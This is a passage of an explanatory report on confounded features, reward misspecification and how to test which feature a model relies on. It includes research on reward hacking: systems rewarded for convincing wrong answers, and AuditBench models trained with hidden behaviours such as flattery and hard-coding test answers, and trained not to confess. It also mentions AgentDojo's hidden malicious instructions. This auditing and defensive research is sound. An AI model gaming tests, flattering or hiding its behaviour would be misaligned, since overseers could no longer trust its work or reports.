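Minimax regret training needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels. A simulator can compute the reward from the cheese's actual position, but a reward model trained on large red and small blue boxes may wrongly rate a small red box above a large blue one. It would then assign no regret to an agent that picks the small red box, so the adversary's levels would not correct the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in just these cases.

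*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses this uncertainty by training a policy against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. In the box example, a robot that had to do well whether the person cared about size or redness would look for a large red box. If it could only choose between a large blue box and a small red one, it would still need to know which feature the person cares about.

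### Separating confounded goals from other causes

Bad behaviour alone doesn't show that an agent learned a confounded feature. Langosco and colleagues suggest checking how the behaviour scores on the training reward. If it scores highly, the designer specified the wrong reward. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly, so its goal must differ from the training reward. The check also requires evidence that the agent is still competent, since an agent that gets stuck would score badly too.

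| Behaviour | Reward used in training | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs past a moved coin | Correct | The agent learned the wrong goal |
| The agent dies on an obstacle | Correct | The agent lacks ability |
| The robot arm spins | Learned from comparisons | The reward model relied on the wrong feature |
| The spoon reaches the mouth without food | Learned without information about the food | The reward model couldn't observe the intended feature |
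| A system writes convincing but wrong answers | Evaluators' approval | The evaluators rewarded mistakes |

The empty spoon example comes from another experiment by Tien and colleagues. Hiding the information about food from the reward model reduced the agent's success rate from 97.3% to 4.0%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information, so the agent's lack of it doesn't explain the drop.

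The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the convincing but wrong answers as its example of a misspecified goal and the coin agent as its example of misgeneralisation. The answers point to a misspecified goal only if the evaluators, like the engineer who overlooks bugs, approved some of them during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general form of misspecification, in which developers replace complex human intentions with simpler scores and train models to maximise those scores.

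These causes are harder to separate in language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on feedback may reward looking correct instead of completing the task, and that a small difference in goals can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Scoring each intermediate step could catch some errors earlier, but the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would detect an agent with the wrong goal. AgentDojo, a test environment, measures whether malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs change what it does. An agent that fails this test is vulnerable to manipulation, but it may not have learned a wrong goal from its training data.

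A stronger test would be to train a language-model agent with a correct reward on tasks where two goals coincide, test it on tasks where they differ, and then repeat the training with the correlation broken. Murray and colleagues did something close to this for single answers when they retrained Tülu 3 with true premises added to its "When did X invent Y?" questions. Doing the same with an agent's training tasks would show whether the correlation had caused its behaviour.

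## How to tell which feature a model relies on

Retraining a model with a correlation removed shows what that correlation caused, but it requires the training data and a good guess about which correlation to remove. Most tests examine the finished model instead:

| Test | What the developer needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on conflict examples | Labelled examples on which two known features disagree | Which of the two the model follows on those examples |
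| Worst-group accuracy | Labels for every feature that defines the groups | Whether the model fails on one of the listed combinations |
| Edited inputs | A way to change one feature and little else | Whether the feature affects the output |
| Probes | The model's activations, and examples labelled by feature | Whether the activations contain information about the feature |
| Explanation tools | Usually the model's internals, and inputs that contain the feature | Clues about what to test next |

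### Conflict examples and groups

A wrong answer on a conflict example may mean that the model is weak. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) notes that poor classifiers, such as those for similar dog breeds, often fail because they have underfitted or confuse the classes. In HappyFaces, smiling faces with no writing would be a useful control. If a classifier labels those correctly but fails when the word SAD appears on them, the word is causing the errors.

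Correct answers can also mislead if the test questions contain a shortcut. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) examines questions that ask for the size of an object in a video. A simple model that never saw the videos scored 61.4%, mostly by giving the typical size for each kind of object. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a video model used the videos, though the result doesn't show that video models answer the same way as the simple model.

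Worst-group accuracy covers only the features in the group labels. CivilComments, the collection of online comments, has labels for eight demographic identities. *UNMASK* found three other features that affected the classifiers it tested: derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you", so a classifier could do well in every identity group and still rely on one of these features.

### Changing one feature at a time

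We can test whether a feature affects a model's output by editing that feature in the input and seeing whether the output changes. For example, the two-weight model with weights (0.4, 0.2) outputs 1 on the input (2, 1). Reversing the sign of the unintended feature gives the input (−2, 1) and an output of −0.6, a change of 1.6. Reversing the sign of the intended feature changes the output by only 0.4.

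*UNMASK* automates this test for text. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, and the experimenters measure how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern falls.

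One study tested which patterns BERT and RoBERTa rely on in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that predicted the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it had an odds ratio of 10 with its label.

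Rewriting a sentence to remove a pattern also changes other things. When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each pattern's own effect. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

### What a probe shows

A probe can recover a feature that the model does not use. The two-weight model with weights (0, 1) does not use its first input number, but a probe trained on the inputs would recover that number perfectly. The noise filter in Müller and Berens's rebalanced network was a similar case.

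A probe may detect something other than the feature it was trained to find. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary probes for a concept with probes trained on properties that only tend to accompany it. Many accurate probes relied heavily on these properties, much like the deception probes described earlier.

To show that a model uses a feature, an experimenter has to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes this approach for text classifiers. But the change may remove more than that feature. When *UNMASK* erased the directions for the verified patterns from BERT's activations, accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by about 15 points.

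### Explanation tools and unsuspected features

The tests above check a feature that someone already suspects. Explanation tools might reveal a feature that nobody suspects, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class.

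One study tested whether a classifier relied on a particular signal by adding that signal to pictures the classifier had put in other classes. The study called the classifier defective if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the class associated with the signal, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

Besides heatmaps, they tested concept activation, which measures how much the output depends on a user-defined concept, and training-point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

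Heatmaps highlighted the tag when the pictures contained it. On the hand X-rays, the defective classifier's heatmaps averaged 0.65 to 0.81 in similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0. But heatmaps for the normal classifier, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a classifier uses it. Concept activation gave fewer false alarms, but someone had to name the concept first. Neither method reliably detected the blur.

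Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two classifiers' heatmaps on pictures without the tag, as a developer who didn't know about it might see them. They conclude that the tools don't reveal the problem. Their numbers are less clear, because the two classifiers' maps differed for three of the four heatmap methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a developer usually has just one classifier and so can't make this comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

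In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The median ratings for a defective classifier were:

| Tool | Not told about possible spurious signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

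Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the classifier. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept activation still raised some doubt, since the median for a normal classifier was 4 with either tool.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score the tools and argues that some may detect unknown spurious correlations after all. The defective classifiers in Adebayo and colleagues' study relied almost entirely on the spurious signal. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* criticises earlier tests on text for using only such extreme cases. Partial reliance is presumably harder to notice.

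#### Newer tools on language models

In *AuditBench*, a larger test on language models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess, which removed most of the confessions. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an investigator, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

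At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, and raised that share to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools. No tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the models hardest to audit.

Forming the right hypothesis was often the obstacle. One model had learned to hard-code the answers to programming tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components that ideally each represent one concept, found components for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator saw them but asked only general coding questions, and missed the behaviour. Researchers had planted these behaviours, so the test doesn't measure how well the tools find confounded features. But a developer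 looking for an unsuspected feature also has to think of the right hypothesis.

Sparse autoencoders may not be needed to tell which feature a model relies on. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports that they looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but that simpler methods achieved similar results.

### Have large models outgrown the problem?

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* looks for unintended features in models trained on web-scale data by starting from the models' mistakes. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. It reviewed these errors and attributed 1,717 to a misleading cue. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these attributions.

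To verify each cue, the experimenters had GPT-4o write two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. For the answer "sunny", the cue might be a person holding an umbrella. An image generator drew ten pictures from each description. The experimenters kept a correlation if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate with the cue present, which left 124 correlations.

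With ten pictures in each set, a 30-point difference is three pictures. A model that answers correctly half the time, with or without the cue, would show a difference at least that large in the expected direction about 13% of the time. With three independent models, the chance that at least one would is about a third. Some of the 124 may therefore have passed by luck. The two sets also differ in more than the cue, because the generator drew each picture separately.

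The experimenters tested 15 models. These are five of them:

| Model | The 124 original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

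No model scored above 35.0% on the original questions, but these were all questions GPT-4o had answered wrong, which partly explains the low scores. The generated pictures are better evidence because o3 wasn't used to choose the correlations, yet it was 35 points less accurate on them than on ordinary questions. The ordinary questions may also be easier in other ways, so the cue may not explain the whole gap.

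Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, while asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 25.0%.

#### Training on some correlations and testing on others

The experimenters then fine-tuned two smaller models on some of the correlations and tested them on original questions from the 20% they had held out:

| Fine-tuning data | Held-out correlations: Llama 3.2 11B | Held-out correlations: Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Ordinary questions: Llama | Ordinary questions: Qwen |
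|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Both | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

The paper suggests that models can learn a general skill of ignoring shortcuts, but they may have learned a new shortcut instead. In the generated pictures, the most prominent cue always pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by rejecting the obvious choice. That would also explain why accuracy fell on ordinary questions, where the obvious choice is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data penalises this strategy, yet most of the gain remained, so the new shortcut probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

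Large models still had the problem in early 2025. The newest ones in this test, o3 and o4-mini, are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Murray and colleagues found unwarranted contradictions in commercial models from late 2025, which suggests that the problem persisted at least beyond that generation.

### Features that are needed in context

An umbrella is real evidence of rain, even though it can mislead. A good model should give it some weight and still notice the sunshine. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish such features from irrelevant ones with two probabilities:

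- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question.

The name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, since replacing it with another director's name leaves a positive review positive. Removing the word "not" from "the film is not good" reverses the meaning, so "not" is often necessary. But it isn't sufficient for a negative review, because "not bad" is mild praise.

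Features that should never affect the output need a different test from features that sometimes should. If changing the director's name changes the output, the model has a fault. Deleting "not" is less conclusive, because the output may change even when the model is reading correctly. To test for over-reliance on "not", the experimenter has to keep the word and change its context, for example from "not good" to "not bad".

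Changing the context can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but where the second doesn't follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI, but on only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice and adverbs like "probably", so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar grammar.

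*UNMASK* avoids part of this problem by requiring each edit to preserve the correct answer. For example, changing "will not grow" to "will stay flat" removes the negation word but keeps the meaning. In its test on film reviews, 13 sentiment-related word patterns predicted the labels well enough to test, and BERT's output depended on none of them. BERT could evidently still classify the reviews when the same sentiment appeared in other words.

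Joshi and colleagues found that deleting a needed feature from a model's representation significantly hurt performance. Balancing the training data is safer, but accuracy may still vary with the feature, because the feature helps determine the label.

### Rules and exemplars

A model can also fail on a conflict example without preferring the unintended feature. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) separates rule-based learners, which use as few features as they need to explain the labels, from exemplar-based learners, which compare a new input with the training examples on all their features.

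Their experiment has three training conditions, which translate easily to HappyFaces. The test is always a smiling face marked SAD, and the designer wants a classifier for expressions:

| Condition | Labelled "happy" | Labelled "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Smiling, HAPPY | Unsmiling, SAD |
| Zero shot | Smiling, HAPPY | Unsmiling, HAPPY |
| Partial exposure | Smiling, HAPPY | Unsmiling, SAD and unsmiling, HAPPY |

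Under partial exposure, unsmiling faces are labeled "sad" whichever word they carry. A rule-based learner concludes that only the expression matters and answers "happy" on the test. An exemplar-based learner is undecided because the test picture shares its expression with one group of examples and its word with another. Two of the four rules from earlier, "follow the expression" and "happy only if both are", still fit the labels, so the labels permit either response.

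Accuracy under cue conflict minus 50% measures which feature the learner prefers. Accuracy under zero shot minus accuracy under partial exposure measures how exemplar-based the learner is. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with the presence of the word "film" as the unintended feature. The network scored 19.7% under cue conflict. On reviews containing "film", it scored 84% when it had never seen the word in training (zero shot), but 30.1% when it had seen the word only in reviews with one label (partial exposure).

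Image classifiers showed the same pattern on CelebA. A network trained to recognise gender classified 60.2% of blond men correctly when its training data included blond women but no blond men. When Dasgupta and colleagues removed the blond women, accuracy rose to 75.1%, even though those examples had been correctly labelled.

Dasgupta and colleagues say that people usually follow the rule under partial exposure, based on earlier psychology research rather than new experiments. That research also includes evidence that people make exemplar-based judgements. Neither approach is always better, since a rule-based learner can overgeneralise when a category has many rare exceptions.

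Worst-group accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier fails because a word is unfamiliar or because extra training examples lowered its accuracy. Suppose two classifiers each score 50% on smiling faces marked SAD after partial exposure. If the first would also score 50% after zero-shot training, which leaves out the extra examples, then the unfamiliar word is enough to make it fail. If the second would score 90% after zero-shot training, the extra examples lowered its accuracy, and removing them would help.

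Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the strength of the correlation doesn't capture the difference either. They trained on other mixtures with the same correlation as partial exposure (0.58), and accuracy on the test combination was much higher. This isn't surprising, because those mixtures included some examples of the test combination, but it does show that datasets with equal correlations can differ greatly in which feature combinations they leave out.

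### Which distribution shifts come from confounded features

These experiments involve two kinds of distribution shift. After partial exposure, the network meets a new combination of familiar features, and after zero-shot training it meets a new feature value. Several other shifts have nothing to do with confounding:

| Shift | Example in HappyFaces | Does it create conflict examples? |
|---|---|---|
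| New combination | Smiling faces marked SAD | Yes |
| New feature value | Smiling faces marked with an unfamiliar word | No, unless the new word also suggests a label |
| Lower image quality | Darker or noisier pictures | No |
| Different class proportions | Mostly smiling faces marked HAPPY | No |
| New definition of the label | The designer now counts smirks as "sad" | Not by itself |

The recurrent network scored 84% on a new value but only 30.1% on a new combination, so success on the first test is weak evidence of success on the second. The two tests can even rank classifiers in opposite orders. If blurring hides the expression but leaves the word legible, a classifier that reads the word will beat an expression classifier on blurred pictures whose word matches the expression, but it will fail on every smiling face marked SAD.

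Success on one confounded feature doesn't guarantee success on another. In the *UNMASK* experiments, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS and BERT about 52.4%, but on CivilComments RoBERTa had the lower worst-group accuracy, 55.7% against 59.0%. Likewise, last-layer retraining was the best training method on CivilComments but did no better than ordinary training on MNLI and HANS.

The pattern of the correlation may also matter. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2025) generated about 152,000 images for *Spawrious*, a benchmark in which either each class goes with one background or a group of classes goes with a group of backgrounds. Leading methods for improving worst-group accuracy performed poorly on it.

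A developer who can't list the features in advance can still hold out whole datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It trains a linear classifier on sparse autoencoder components, removes one dataset at a time, and compares each component's weight before and after. A stable weight suggests that the component represents a real feature of attacks. If the weight shrinks to almost nothing or changes sign, the component probably depended on a quirk of the removed dataset, such as the layout of its emails. Like IRM, the method can't detect a spurious correlation that is equally strong in every dataset.
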